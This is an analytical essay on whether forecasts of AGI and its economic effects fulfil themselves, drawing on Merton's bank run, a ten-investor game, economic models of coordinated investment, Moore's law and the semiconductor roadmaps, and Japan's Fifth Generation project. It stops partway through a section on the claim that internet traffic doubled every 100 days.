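# Forecasts of AGI and its economic consequences, and whether they are self-fulfilling

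## How a forecast can help bring about what it predicts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can. Several companies are trying to build it. These companies, their investors and many researchers publish forecasts of when AGI will arrive and how it will affect the economy. Readers of these forecasts include investors, lawmakers, and engineers choosing where to work. If enough of them believe a forecast and act on it, they may change how likely it is to come true.

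The dates in these forecasts depend heavily on what the forecaster means by AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the American research organisation RAND, uses nearly the definition above. It compares this with a stricter target from a large survey of AI researchers, machines that outperform humans at every task. The researchers' median forecast was 2047 for such machines and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to use. A looser term, transformative AI, covers any AI with a large and lasting effect on living standards or human survival, whether or not it meets a definition of AGI.

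Economic forecasts differ even more. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) contrasts two. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years, while Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects decades of progress within a few years. A common forecast is that income will shift from workers to the owners of the machines, though forecasters disagree about whether wages would fall. The boldest expect such abundance that money and private capital lose much of their present role. Sarma and colleagues rate forecasts of output and employment "low" in robustness, and trends in computing power and investment "high".

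### Merton's bank

The sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy". *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) begins with a theorem of W. I. Thomas, "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences", and illustrates it with an invented example. In 1932, the Last National Bank is flourishing when a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. No bank keeps enough cash to repay all its depositors at once, so each withdrawal makes failure more likely and gives the next depositor a better reason to withdraw, until the bank becomes insolvent within two days.

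Merton contrasted the bank with Halley's comet, whose orbit stays the same whatever astronomers predict. Such prophecies are hard to study because, as Merton also noticed, whoever spread the rumour can point to the closed bank as proof that they were right from the start. He called this a "reign of error".

The opposite case is a self-defeating forecast, which Merton called a "suicidal prophecy". It fails, or comes true later, because people acted on it. In a 1936 essay, Merton had given the example of Marx's prediction that workers would grow steadily poorer. Socialist preaching led workers to form unions and bargain for better terms, which slowed their impoverishment. A forecast of mass unemployment from AI could fail in the same way if governments acted on it soon enough.

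Merton's definition requires the belief to be false at the outset. This condition fits the belief that a solvent bank is insolvent, but it is hard to apply to a technology forecast, because nobody can establish today that a prediction about 2035 is false. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, avoids this problem by asking whether a different belief would have produced a different outcome. If a teacher thinks a pupil is gifted and the pupil does well, the prophecy fulfilled itself only if the same pupil would have done worse under a teacher who thought otherwise.

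Biggs adds a second condition, that at least some of the people involved misunderstand the process and think their belief merely reflects the facts. This excludes British drivers who keep left because they expect others to, since they know why the rule holds. The condition is too narrow for technology, because engineers and investors often know that they are acting on a shared forecast. In the broader sense that fits AGI, a forecast is self-fulfilling if it comes true partly because people believed it and acted on it, and would otherwise have failed or come true later.

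### Three steps and a problem of proof

A bank run fulfils a prediction of the bank's failure almost immediately, because the withdrawals are themselves the failure. A forecast of AGI and its economic effects needs three steps to fulfil itself. Belief in the forecast must first move money, talent or policy (the funding step). The added money and effort must then produce the predicted technology (the capability step). Finally, the technology, or belief in it, must produce the predicted economic change (the economic step). In *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, Herrera (2026) describes a similar chain from finance to infrastructure to capability to productivity, with expected productivity feeding back into finance. He stresses that capability makes productivity possible but does not guarantee it. His framework is conceptual and not tested on data.

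The funding step can succeed without the capability step. Biggs recounts the case of Charles Ponzi, who in Boston in 1920 promised investors 50 per cent in 45 days from trading international postal coupons. Ponzi never attempted the trade and paid early investors out of later deposits. Deposits quadrupled every month, and in July about twenty thousand people invested. Since the business could create no value, only belief can explain the inflow. An AI developer, unlike Ponzi, spends the money on something that may work, and the capability step depends on how much the spending improves its chances.

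It is hard to prove that a forecast fulfilled itself, because money tends to go to forecasts that look right, and some of them look right because they are. In a few settings, researchers can test by experiment whether a belief caused an outcome or correctly predicted it. Psychologists have told teachers that randomly chosen pupils had unusual promise, and under the most favourable conditions those pupils scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on later IQ tests. Teachers' beliefs can therefore affect pupils' results. But Biggs also reports that teachers' ordinary expectations mostly match their pupils' earlier results, which leaves fewer false beliefs to come true than Merton's essay suggests.

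The evidence on banks gives weaker support to Merton's parable. In the American panic of 1893, banks that suspended withdrawals and later reopened had looked no weaker beforehand than banks that escaped unharmed, so runs did hit sound banks. But Biggs finds little evidence that runs often made solvent banks fail. Studies of the 1930s, including the Chicago panic of 1932 in which Merton set his story, found that the banks that failed had been weaker to begin with. Solvent banks could survive because large depositors, who knew more about their finances, continued to trust them. Krugman (1996), in *Are Currency Crises Self-Fulfilling?*, similarly argues that when speculators attack a currency, it is very hard to tell whether the crisis was avoidable or reasonable worries about the future had made it inevitable.

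Nobody can rerun the last decade of AI research without the forecasts, so a made-up example helps to show what one would need to know to judge their effect.

### Ten investors

Suppose that ten investors can each put $50 billion into an AI project. Each one who does so receives $100 billion if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails. Suppose also that the chance of success is 9% times the number who invest. With *n* investors, each can expect to gain, in billions of dollars,

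100 × 0.09*n* − 50 = 9*n* − 50.

This is positive only when *n* is six or more, so an investor gains only if at least five others join. Someone who expects all the others to stay out, or all of them to invest, should do the same, so "nobody invests" and "everybody invests" are both stable. Any number of investors in between is unstable. If five invest, for example, each expects to lose $5 billion and wants to leave, and if six invest, an outsider could expect to gain $13 billion by joining.

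Suppose a forecaster whom everyone trusts announces that the project has a 90% chance of success. All ten invest, and the chance becomes 90%. If the forecaster instead announced that the project was hopeless, nobody would invest, and that forecast would also be correct. A forecast of 60% would turn out too low, because 60% of $100 billion exceeds the $50 billion stake, so everyone would invest and raise the chance to 90%. The forecast works by changing what each investor expects the others to do. Each will invest if persuaded that, on average, about five of the other nine will.

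The result depends on the assumption that more investment raises the chance of success. If the chance is 30% regardless of spending, each investor would lose $20 billion on average, so no accurate forecast would justify investing. A false forecast of 90% could still raise the full $500 billion, but the project would have a 70% chance of failing. If the chance is 90% regardless of spending, everyone invests anyway, and the 90% forecast is accurate but not self-fulfilling.

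| Chance of success | Expected gain, investing alone | Expected gain each, if all ten invest | What a believed forecast of 90% does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% × number investing | −$41bn | +$40bn | Makes itself true |
| 30% regardless | −$20bn | −$20bn | Raises money for a probable failure |
| 90% regardless | +$40bn | +$40bn | Describes what would happen anyway |

In hindsight, a success looks the same in each row, with a confident forecast, $500 billion spent and a working product. Telling the rows apart requires knowing how the chance of success depends on spending, which one can't infer from the size of the investment. For AGI, more money would probably overcome some obstacles but not others.

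### Economists' models of coordinated investment

Development economists have studied versions of the case in the first row since the 1940s. In 1943 Paul Rosenstein-Rodan argued that a poor country may stay poor because each new factory needs customers, who would have to earn their wages at other new factories. Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny formalized this "big push" idea in 1989. In their model, a modern factory has high fixed costs and is profitable only if it sells a lot. The demand comes from the incomes that modern factories generate, so an economy can settle with few of them or with many.

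Krugman (1989), in *History vs. Expectations*, a working paper whose final version appeared in 1991, pointed out that the outcome in that model is entirely a matter of self-fulfilling prophecy, and asked when this would hold more generally. His own model has two industries. Pay in the first is fixed. In the second, workers produce more the more of them there are, so pay there is below the first industry's when nobody works in it and above it when everybody does. If workers could switch at no cost, they would all go wherever they expected the rest to go, and the starting point would not matter. Once switching is costly, the starting point can settle the matter. Expectations can override it only if

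*r*² < 4*βγ*,

where *r* is the interest rate, *β* is the strength of the benefit that workers in the second industry confer on one another, and *γ* is the speed at which labour can move. When *r* is high, people care little about what others will do years from now. When *β* is small, other people's choices hardly affect them. And when *γ* is small, pay will stay near its present level for a long time whatever anyone believes, so workers follow present pay. With *r* at 0.1 and *β* at 1, expectations lose all their influence once *γ* falls to 0.0025. Even where the inequality holds, they decide the outcome only if the economy starts in a middle range between the two extremes.

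This suggests that AI forecasts influence investors most when the investors are patient, one firm's spending improves another's prospects (for instance, by training engineers who later change employers), and resources can move quickly.

Whole economies may not often have two such resting points. Hopenhayn (2023) modelled firms that enter markets, adopt technology and buy from one another, using data from the United States and India. In the model, firms' choices reinforced each other enough for small distortions to have large effects, but more than one equilibrium was possible only in highly distorted economies. In an economy with only one equilibrium, a forecast could not by itself cause a move from one stable state to another, but it could still make a technology arrive sooner or on a larger scale, which would meet the broader definition of self-fulfilment.

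Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, applies related ideas to the present boom. The economy in his model has one stable state with little AI capital and another with a lot. It never leaves the first if investors price assets correctly, but a spell of excessive optimism can move it to the second. High valuations raise investment, and the new AI capital does work that people used to do, which shifts income toward its owners. Owners save more as they grow richer, and their saving eventually lowers the interest rate enough to sustain the larger stock of capital. In Caballero's account, a correction that comes too early returns the economy to the low-capital state, while a later one lowers valuations but leaves the installed capital in place. Workers in the high-capital state earn higher wages but receive a smaller share of total income.

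In Caballero's model, investors are wrong about their returns, but the economy changes anyway. A forecast of economic transformation can therefore come true even if the profit forecast that motivated the investment fails. However, Caballero assumes that AI capital can do workers' tasks from the beginning, and investors are mistaken only about its returns.

All of these models leave out rivalry. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces one line of thought to Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, who argued in 1993 that people would stop at nothing to be first to superintelligent machines because the gains would be so great. The paper concludes that belief in a transformative AGI creates competitive pressure to build it first. A forecast can therefore encourage investment by raising the expected prize as well as the perceived chance of winning it. In the row where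 the chance is fixed at 30%, raising the expected prize from $100 billion to $170 billion would be enough to justify the $50 billion stake. Fear of missing out resembles the bank run in that one possible mistake seems worse than the other. But a depositor who withdraws from a sound bank loses little, while an investor who backs a failed AGI project may lose the whole stake.

### Why anyone should believe the forecast

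A forecast moves money only if people believe it, and economists distinguish between costly statements and costless ones. Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market is the standard account of costly signals. Employers in the model cannot observe an applicant's ability, but able people find education less burdensome than others do. A degree can therefore identify able applicants even if they learned nothing from it, because less able people would not find it worth the effort.

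Cheap talk is a statement the speaker can make without penalty, whether or not it is true. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that it can still carry information, and that it can carry more when the speaker's and listener's interests are closer. If their interests differ a little, the speaker can credibly give a rough range but not an exact figure, and if they differ a lot, the listener learns nothing and should ignore the message.

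The ten investors can believe one another when they say "I shall invest", even though the statement is not binding. When success depends on how many invest, each wants to invest if the others do, and none gains by persuading the others to invest while he stays out. A developer that stands to collect $500 billion, however, wants the investors to pay in every row of the table, so it has reason to announce 90% in every row. The announcement therefore does not help them find out which row they are in.

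Buying chips with personal savings is a better signal that a developer believes the forecast than giving an interview, provided that the purchase would hurt a nonbeliever more than a believer. That condition may not hold for a founder who spends other people's money and keeps part of any gain. Even a costly signal is only evidence of sincerity, and a sincere forecast can be wrong. Biggs illustrates this with homeopaths. Those who believe most firmly in their remedies produce the strongest placebo effect and attract the most patients, so over time the trade fills with sincere believers. Something similar could happen among founders who raise money for AGI.

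Sarma and colleagues treat investment as one of the stronger signals about AI progress because investors have their own money at stake, but they warn that markets can be irrational. Investment is also a less independent signal if forecasts help to raise it. When spending has risen because of earlier forecasts, a forecaster who responds by predicting AGI sooner is counting the same opinion twice.

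### Expectations, performativity and "deep hype"

Sociologists have described the funding step without assuming that anyone calculates odds. Beckert (2011), in *Imagined futures. Fictionality in economic action*, argues that people organise their economic activity around mental pictures of the future, which he calls fictional expectations because they are not confined to facts. According to *Imagined Futures and Capitalist Dynamics* (2017), UC Irvine's notice for a lecture he gave there, sharing such pictures frees people from "paralyzing doubt", so they can commit resources and coordinate even if the pictures prove inaccurate. The 60% forecast had this effect in the ten-investor example.

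Michel Callon and Donald MacKenzie use the related term "performativity" for the way economic theories and models can help create the conditions they describe. MacKenzie's best-known case is a formula for pricing stock options. After traders in Chicago adopted it during the 1970s, market prices moved closer to the prices it predicted, then moved away again after the crash of 1987. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes scenarios of AI's future for typically leaving out this kind of feedback.

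The sociology of expectations studies this effect in new technologies. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), an analysis of essays about AGI, summarises the field's central claim that promising a technology creates conditions, such as investment, talent and legitimacy, that make the promise more likely to be kept. The paper adds the idea of a "vanguard vision", in which the people closest to a technology claim the authority to define which futures are possible and which are desirable.

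*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) gives the most critical version of this argument. Ordinary hype gathers around a product or a breakthrough and fades when the product disappoints. Deep hype promises a transformation of civilisation at no fixed date, so almost nothing in the present can refute it, and it can attract attention and investment for much longer. The paper argues that deep hype about AGI lasts because there is no agreement on what AGI is, what it will be used for, when it will come, how it will make money, or how it will affect the economy and government. Venture capitalists, who back companies long before they show a profit, gain from keeping the promise broad, and their investment makes it seem more credible. The paper's examples include the statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the price of many goods "will eventually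 fall dramatically".

The paper is a theoretical study of public statements and documents. It shows convincingly that promises about AGI are vague in ways that suit people who are raising money, but it doesn't estimate how much they would have raised with more exact promises. OpenAI's funding round of up to $40 billion in April 2025, then the largest ever for a private technology company, came more than two years after ChatGPT's release. Belsunces Gonçalves accepts that the visible progress of such products makes the AGI story more credible.

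The premise that AGI is technically infeasible has also become harder to defend. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI's models improved from about 43% in 2020 to 86% in 2023 on MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects. By February 2026 a Google model scored roughly 85% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles designed to resist memorisation. Sarma and colleagues warn that high scores can partly reflect training aimed at the test. Still, investors have been able to watch part of the capability step happen, which Ponzi's customers never could. Promises of abundance are harder to check, and the deep-hype account fits them better.

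### Forecasts as a way to coordinate

Sarma and colleagues call the same feedback reflexivity and are less alarmed by it. They write that optimistic forecasts bring in funding and talent and may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent. They consider this "not inherently problematic", and their main example is Moore's law, an observation about computer chips that became the industry's shared schedule. Shared expectations about AGI could likewise help people time safety research, regulation and the building of infrastructure. A government that took a short timeline seriously might prepare for job losses that it would otherwise have responded to too late.

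This argument rests on one successful precedent, and Sarma and colleagues recognize how it could go wrong. Forecasters and AI companies share friends and incentives, so they may err in the same direction, and a self-reinforcing narrative can steer a whole field toward a mistake as easily as toward a useful goal. In one row of the table, for example, ten investors coordinate perfectly on a project with a 30% chance of success.

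One of their recommendations is that forecasters answer conditional questions, such as how a timeline would change under different levels of investment, because a decision-maker can learn little from a bare probability about what any action would achieve. In the first row of the table, a forecaster who took this advice would publish "9% for each investor who joins" instead of "90%". The investors could then see that the outcome depended on them and that six would be enough to make the investment pay.

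## Moore's law: a forecast that became an industry's schedule

Moore's law, Sarma and colleagues' example of a useful shared forecast, began as a short magazine article about the cost of electronics. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, was directing research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor. The editors of *Electronics* asked him to predict the next ten years of the components business.

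In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) based his forecast on the cost per component. Components on the same chip share the cost of the silicon and its packaging, so each becomes cheaper as their number grows. Beyond a certain number, however, too many chips are defective and the cost per component rises again. In 1965 that cost was lowest at about 50 components per chip. This number had roughly doubled every year, and Moore saw no reason for the doubling to stop for at least ten more years, which would bring it to 65,000 by 1975. He also predicted that products such as home computers and "personal portable communications equipment" would follow.

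A chip of about that complexity did appear in 1975, and Moore (1975) explained the growth in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*. Since 1959, the number of components on the most complex chips had risen about 65,000-fold. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 and finer lines for a factor of 32. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called cleverness, mostly ways of filling space that earlier designs had wasted. Little wasted space was left, so Moore expected growth to slow to a doubling every two years by about 1980.

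Neither article gives the familiar figure of eighteen months. Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, asked other writers about it, but none could trace it to a source. He found that the density of memory chips introduced between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s doubled about every 26 months. He argues that the law owes part of its reputation for accuracy to changes in its definition. Moore's graphs also left out the years 1965 to 1968, when hardly any chip on sale came close to the limit Moore was plotting.

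It is unclear when the industry began to act on Moore's forecast. Speaking of 1975, Moore told Mollick, "I don't think anybody was planning their business around it". *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of the law at Fairchild and Intel, argues that Moore designed the law as a tool for driving innovation, selling chips and beating competitors. Both accounts may be right, since a company can use a forecast to motivate its engineers and persuade its customers before its rivals plan around it.

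### From rule of thumb to roadmap

Rival chip makers did eventually plan by Moore's law. Flamm (2009), in *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination*, writes that they kept to its timetable because they believed their competitors would, whether or not doing so maximized their profit. Fear of Japanese competition later led them to coordinate formally. In 1987 a Pentagon advisory board warned that American chip makers were rapidly losing ground. The Defense Department then agreed to pay half the cost of SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chip makers with a budget of $200 million a year.

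*International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004), an account from inside SEMATECH, reports that in 1991 a government advisory committee gathered nearly 100 people to ask whether the United States could get about one chip generation ahead of the expected pace by 2000. They thought it could, though some in the industry wondered whether the speed-up would pay. The Semiconductor Industry Association took over the work and put Moore, by then chairman of Intel, in charge. In November 1992, about 200 people from companies, universities and government met in Texas and agreed on a fifteen-year plan.

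This plan, called a roadmap, set targets for each chip generation up to 2007, such as the width of the smallest features, the capacity of memory chips and the cost of processing a square centimetre of silicon. The planners also divided that cost among the stages of production, allowing up to 35% for lithography, which prints the circuit pattern. A company that made lithography machines could therefore see what its next machine had to do, by what year, and roughly what chip makers could afford to spend on that stage.

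The 1994 revision of the roadmap covered the years to 2010 and took Moore's law as its central assumption, with chip complexity quadrupling every three years. Many experts doubted that the industry could keep up this rate. The forecast still became the official schedule, partly because the planners could not agree on how progress would slow. SEMATECH organised its research around the roadmap, and the American government used it to help decide which chip research to fund.

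SEMATECH also wanted a new generation every two years instead of every three. According to Flamm, the next generation arrived a year ahead of the 1994 schedule, and the 1997 roadmap adopted the two-year interval. Industry associations from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan then joined the Americans in an international roadmap. Competitors who agree on when to introduce new technology would normally worry antitrust authorities, but a 1980s American law gave registered research consortia limited immunity.

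### Why they all needed the same pace

No chip maker could keep to the schedule alone, because it needed suppliers' machines to print finer lines. New lithography machines took so long to develop that planners had to choose between designs years in advance. Suppliers risked having no buyers if they finished early, and they delayed their customers if they finished late. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* attributes Intel's promotion of Moore's law and the roadmaps to its dependence on other companies' materials and equipment.

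Chip makers also needed customers who wanted the extra capacity. *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"* (Schaller, 1996) describes how software helped create them. Microsoft's Basic grew from 4,000 lines of code in 1975 to about half a million twenty years later. Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's head of advanced technology, thought this growth explained why there was a market for faster processors at all. Programmers could write bulky programs because they expected memory to become cheaper, and those programs gave people a reason to buy more memory. Schaller found some support for this loop in the software industry but regarded it as unproven.

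These companies were in much the same position as the ten investors, and the roadmap gave each of them reason to expect the others to spend too.

### Belief and its rivals

In 1996 Moore said that a trend like this, once established, becomes "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Schaller quotes him explaining that everyone in the industry knows a company will fall behind if it leaves the curve: "So it sort of drives itself". Carver Mead, a computer scientist whose early calculations had supported the forecast, said that Moore gave engineers "permission to believe" that progress would continue. Both men knew the industry from the inside, but other causes could have produced the same curve.

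One explanation is learning by doing, in which manufacturers waste less as they gain experience with a product, so costs fall even if no one forecasts it. Mollick thinks that economies of scale mattered more than experience in memory chips. Either would explain why a given chip becomes cheaper after its launch, but not why a new generation arrives every two or three years. They do explain why being late was so expensive, because the first company to sell a new chip had already cut its costs by the time the next company entered the market.

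The evidence for competition is stronger. Around 1980, American firms ran into delays when they tried to use ambitious new techniques in their 64K memory chips (which held about 64,000 bits). Mollick argues that in earlier years such delays would have held back the whole generation. This time Japanese firms, which had just finished a government-subsidised research programme, improved their existing designs and beat most of the American firms to market by almost two years. The generation arrived on schedule, a decade before the 1992 roadmap existed.

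The roadmaps also show that a published forecast was not enough to set the pace. Flamm notes that they kept predicting a return to the three-year interval, and that people in the industry repeatedly asked for one because the two-year pace hurt profits. But no firm slowed down, because one that did would gain nothing if its rivals followed and might lose heavily if they didn't. Each firm's pace depended on what it expected its rivals to do, and the official forecast of a slower pace had little effect on that expectation.

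Still, competition doesn't determine what the pace will be. The same firms had competed fiercely at three-year intervals before they competed at two-year ones. Flamm tried to estimate how the shorter interval affected prices. Microprocessor prices, adjusted for quality, fell by about 40% a year from 1991 to 1995 and by about 62% a year from 1995 to 1999. He attributes roughly half of the later decline to cheaper manufacturing, and between a sixth and a third of that half to the shorter interval, which is about a twelfth to a sixth of the total. Flamm considers this an underestimate, because smaller transistors are also faster. But competition was intensifying at the same time, so the roadmap may not have caused the whole speed-up. Flamm had helped, as an official, to devise the policy of opening SEMATECH to foreign firms.

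All of this depended on it being physically possible to make transistors smaller. In 1975 the finest lines were about 5 micrometres wide, and Moore foresaw no basic problem until they reached one micrometre or less. Shrinking a transistor also made it faster, cheaper, more reliable and less power-hungry, so engineers faced few trade-offs. The industry's belief in continued progress did not stop microprocessors from running into what Flamm calls a "brick wall" of heat in 2003 and 2004. Manufacturers went on shrinking transistors every two years, but processor speeds rose much more slowly than before. Designers put several processors on each chip instead, which made software harder to write.

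Chips would probably have improved enormously even without Moore's forecast. The forecast most clearly affected timing, by giving rivals a pace to match and suppliers a date to work towards. That is enough to make it self-fulfilling in the broader sense, but the evidence supports only a modest version of Moore's claim.

### Eighteen times the researchers

Keeping the forecast true took more and more researchers. Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), a news report on an earlier version of the paper, says that research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year, which compounds to a factor of 18 in roughly forty years.

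Bloom and colleagues treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. On that assumption, if the industry had kept its research staff at the early-1970s level, a doubling that once took two years would have taken about 36 by the end of those forty years, even if its engineers still believed firmly in Moore's law. The belief mattered only because companies acted on it by hiring more researchers, and they had to keep hiring more to maintain the same rate of progress.

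Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary on the paper, argues that this should surprise nobody, because after some 25 doublings chips were about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, and the next doubling is a far larger step than the first. This is a fair point about whether ideas are getting "harder" to find, but it doesn't reduce the number of researchers who have to be paid.

### The end of the shared schedule

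People had long predicted that the law would soon fail. Schaller quotes a 1982 history of the industry: "no-one expects Moore's Law to hold for very much longer". In 1995 the analyst Dan Hutcheson expected the price of a transistor to stop falling between 2003 and 2005, but Flamm found that better manufacturing was still lowering microprocessor prices after that. These pessimistic forecasts were not self-fulfilling, because companies could still make money from the next generation of chips.

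Robert Noyce, Moore's co-founder at Intel, wrote in 1977 that economics would probably limit miniaturisation before physics did. The cost of a new chip plant rose from $14 million in 1966 to $1.5 billion in 1995. The last international roadmap came out in 2016, and a broader roadmap for devices and systems replaced it. Intel's dominance, which *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* credits partly to its skilful management of the roadmaps, lasted until the mid-2010s. By September 2022, according to doc.surf's *Moore's law*, the head of the chip designer Nvidia considered the law dead while the head of Intel disagreed, so neither company could still use the forecast to predict what the other would do.

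The industry had strong reasons to keep believing that the old pace would continue, since its plans, suppliers and much of its sales depended on it. Shared expectations had helped firms take steps that were feasible and that customers would pay for, but those expectations could not make the later steps cheaper.

### What made it work

The economic change that Moore predicted did happen. Flamm reports an estimate that better chips accounted for 40% to 60% of the improvement in personal computers' value for money in the late 1990s, and economists credit cheaper computers with a major role in speeding up American productivity growth in those years. The national ambition behind the first roadmaps was less successful. American chip makers recovered in the 1990s, but the share of world chip production from plants in the United States fell from 37% in 1990 to 12% in 2021, according to the Stanford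 Emerging Technology Review (2026).

Moore's law was unusually well suited to guiding an industry because progress was easy to measure and mistakes soon became clear. Anyone could count the components on a chip or measure the width of a line, so companies could not argue for long about whether they were on schedule. AI developers can measure computing power similarly, but they have no agreed unit for AGI. A chip maker that misjudged a generation of chips found out within two or three years, and planners could correct the roadmap, as they did in 1997.

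Most importantly, customers paid for each generation of chips, and for several decades those sales helped to pay for the next generation. The industry expected sales of more than $135 billion in 1995, fifteen years before the most distant targets on its roadmap were due. A leading plant became obsolete in three to five years, so its owner had to recover the cost from chips that people wanted straight away. Nobody in 1994 had to finance the chips of 2010 on faith. Mead recalled that engineers believed in progress only a couple of generations ahead, often without seeing how they would achieve it.

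## Two forecasts that raised money and missed: Fifth Generation computers and internet traffic

Two other forecasts, unlike Moore's law, raised large sums for products that did not yet have customers. In 1982 Japan's government began a ten-year project to build computers that could reason with human knowledge. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid millions of miles of optical fibre because they believed internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The Japanese computers failed commercially. The fibre worked well, but many of the companies that had paid for it went bankrupt before there was enough traffic to fill it.

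### Computers that would reason

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) called its project the Fifth Generation because engineers counted four earlier generations of computer, the first built with vacuum tubes and the second with transistors. The planners based the fifth on logic programming. An ordinary program is a list of instructions, whereas a logic program consists of facts and rules from which the computer works out answers. For example, given that Aiko is Ken's parent, that Ken is Yui's parent, and that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can work out that Aiko is Yui's grandparent. With thousands of rules, the computer has many chains of deduction to explore, and the planners intended to divide them among hundreds of processors working in parallel.

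Shapiro (1992), a computer scientist, quoted a summary of the project's aims that he had written when it was new. MITI wanted complete systems, hardware and software, for the main computer applications of the following decade, which it expected to be "Knowledge Information Processing". It also wanted prestige, because critics abroad accused Japan of exploiting imported knowledge and contributing none of its own. The plan therefore forecast both that engineers would be able to build reasoning machines within ten years and that people would mainly want computers for reasoning.

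The project's budget was modest for its ambition. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the investment at ¥54.15 billion, about $417 million, and the staff at around 100 young engineers. SEMATECH later budgeted nearly as much every two years.

### The response abroad

After Japan's success with 64K memory chips, foreigners had reason to take a ten-year plan from Tokyo seriously. American officials saw the plan as a challenge to their country's technological lead, like the Sputnik satellite in 1957. In 1983 the US Defense Department began the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent $1 billion over ten years on chip design, computer architecture and AI software. Its goal was machine intelligence within the decade. American computer and chip companies also founded a joint research firm, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology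 Corporation (MCC), to do long-range work that each found too risky to pay for alone. They gave it tens of millions of dollars a year.

Japan invited Britain to take part in the project, and a British delegation of academics, civil servants and businesspeople went to the Fifth Generation conference in October 1981. Britain then set up its own programme, Alvey, which ran from 1984 to 1990. It supported research in information technology, including ways of representing expert knowledge in software. Government and industry together put in about £350 million. In Sweden, the telephone-equipment maker Ericsson and the state telephone company started a computer science institute in 1985, also in response to Japan.

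The forecast raised more money abroad than in Japan, and the American initiative alone cost more than twice as much as the Japanese project that provoked it. Foreign governments had reason to spend even if they weren't sure Japan would succeed, as long as they thought falling behind would be worse than wasting the money. Fisher and Severini describe the same competitive pressure in the race for AGI.

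### What the money bought

The Japanese engineers did build five models of a "parallel inference machine", the largest with 512 processors, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum, which is run by the Information Processing Society of Japan. The museum calls the system the fastest and largest of its time for processing knowledge, though few others were building computers for that purpose. Two models are now in the National Science Museum in Tokyo.

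Hardly anyone else had a use for the machines, and both of the plan's forecasts failed. Ordinary processors were improving at the pace of Moore's law, which eroded the speed advantage of specialised hardware, and they ran the software that customers already owned. The applications that sold computers in the following years, such as word processing, spreadsheets and databases, did not need a machine that could draw inferences.

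The American programme had more than twice as much money as Japan's and also ended without machine intelligence, which is some evidence that Japan's problem wasn't simply spending too little. Much of the AI research of the 1980s depended on people writing down knowledge as rules, and nobody found a way to write enough of them. Today's systems instead learn from enormous quantities of data, on chips that no budget could have bought in 1982. The forecasts had raised money in several countries at once, but the money did not produce the predicted capability. This is close to the project in the ten-investor example whose chance of success stays at 30% whatever anyone spends.

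Defenders of the project point out that it advanced the theory of concurrent logic programming, in which many deductions run side by side. According to The New York Times' *'Fifth Generation' Became Japan's Lost Generation* (1992), it also trained hundreds and perhaps thousands of engineers in advanced computer science. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, thought the plan was the most valuable part, because it brought together Japan's leading experts, gathered the best information from abroad and gave industry a shared view of the future. He added that the plan was "as relevant today as it was in 1982". He meant this as praise, but it also implies that most of the plan's goals were still unmet after ten years.

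Many of the favourable judgements came from people with a stake in the field. Shapiro attended the official evaluation workshop in 1992 and compared it to "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials present. Members of what he called the "Logic Programming Mafia" stood up one after another to praise the project and ask for an extension. In *ICOT Evaluation Report*, Tick (1992) described himself as an insider because he had spent a year at the project's research centre on a visiting grant.

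The project did train engineers, but at a high cost. If it trained a thousand, it spent more than $400,000 on each, and many would presumably have learned advanced computing elsewhere. These benefits are a reason not to call the money wasted, but they don't make the forecast right, because the American and British governments had not started billion-dollar programmes out of fear that Japan would train good engineers.

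### Traffic "doubling every 100 days"

The claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days was roughly true of 1995 and 1996. Web browsers and flat-rate pricing brought the public online in those years, and traffic grew about a hundredfold over the two years, or tenfold a year. Doubling every 100 days would mean growth of about 12.5-fold a year. But growth had already slowed sharply by 1997, when the figure started to circulate.

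Dreazen's 2002 Wall Street Journal article, *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, traced the claim to UUNET. This subsidiary of the telephone company WorldCom ran the world's largest internet backbone, the long-distance links that connect local networks. The first formal mention was in a 1997 white paper from the software company Inktomi, which quoted UUNET's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell. Inktomi sold software that keeps copies of web pages close to their readers, which is worth more when networks are short of capacity.

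In April 1998 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Emerging Digital Economy* gave the figure twice. Page 8 attributed it to UUNET, while the introduction stated, with no attribution in the text, that traffic "has been doubling every 100 days". The endnotes for both passages cite only the Inktomi paper. A company's estimate of its own market had become an official statistic, though no one had measured the traffic. The Associated Press then reported the figure as something "the government said". A month later Curt (1998), in the newspaper column *Internet Info for Real People*, observed that this was the one line from the report that had stuck.

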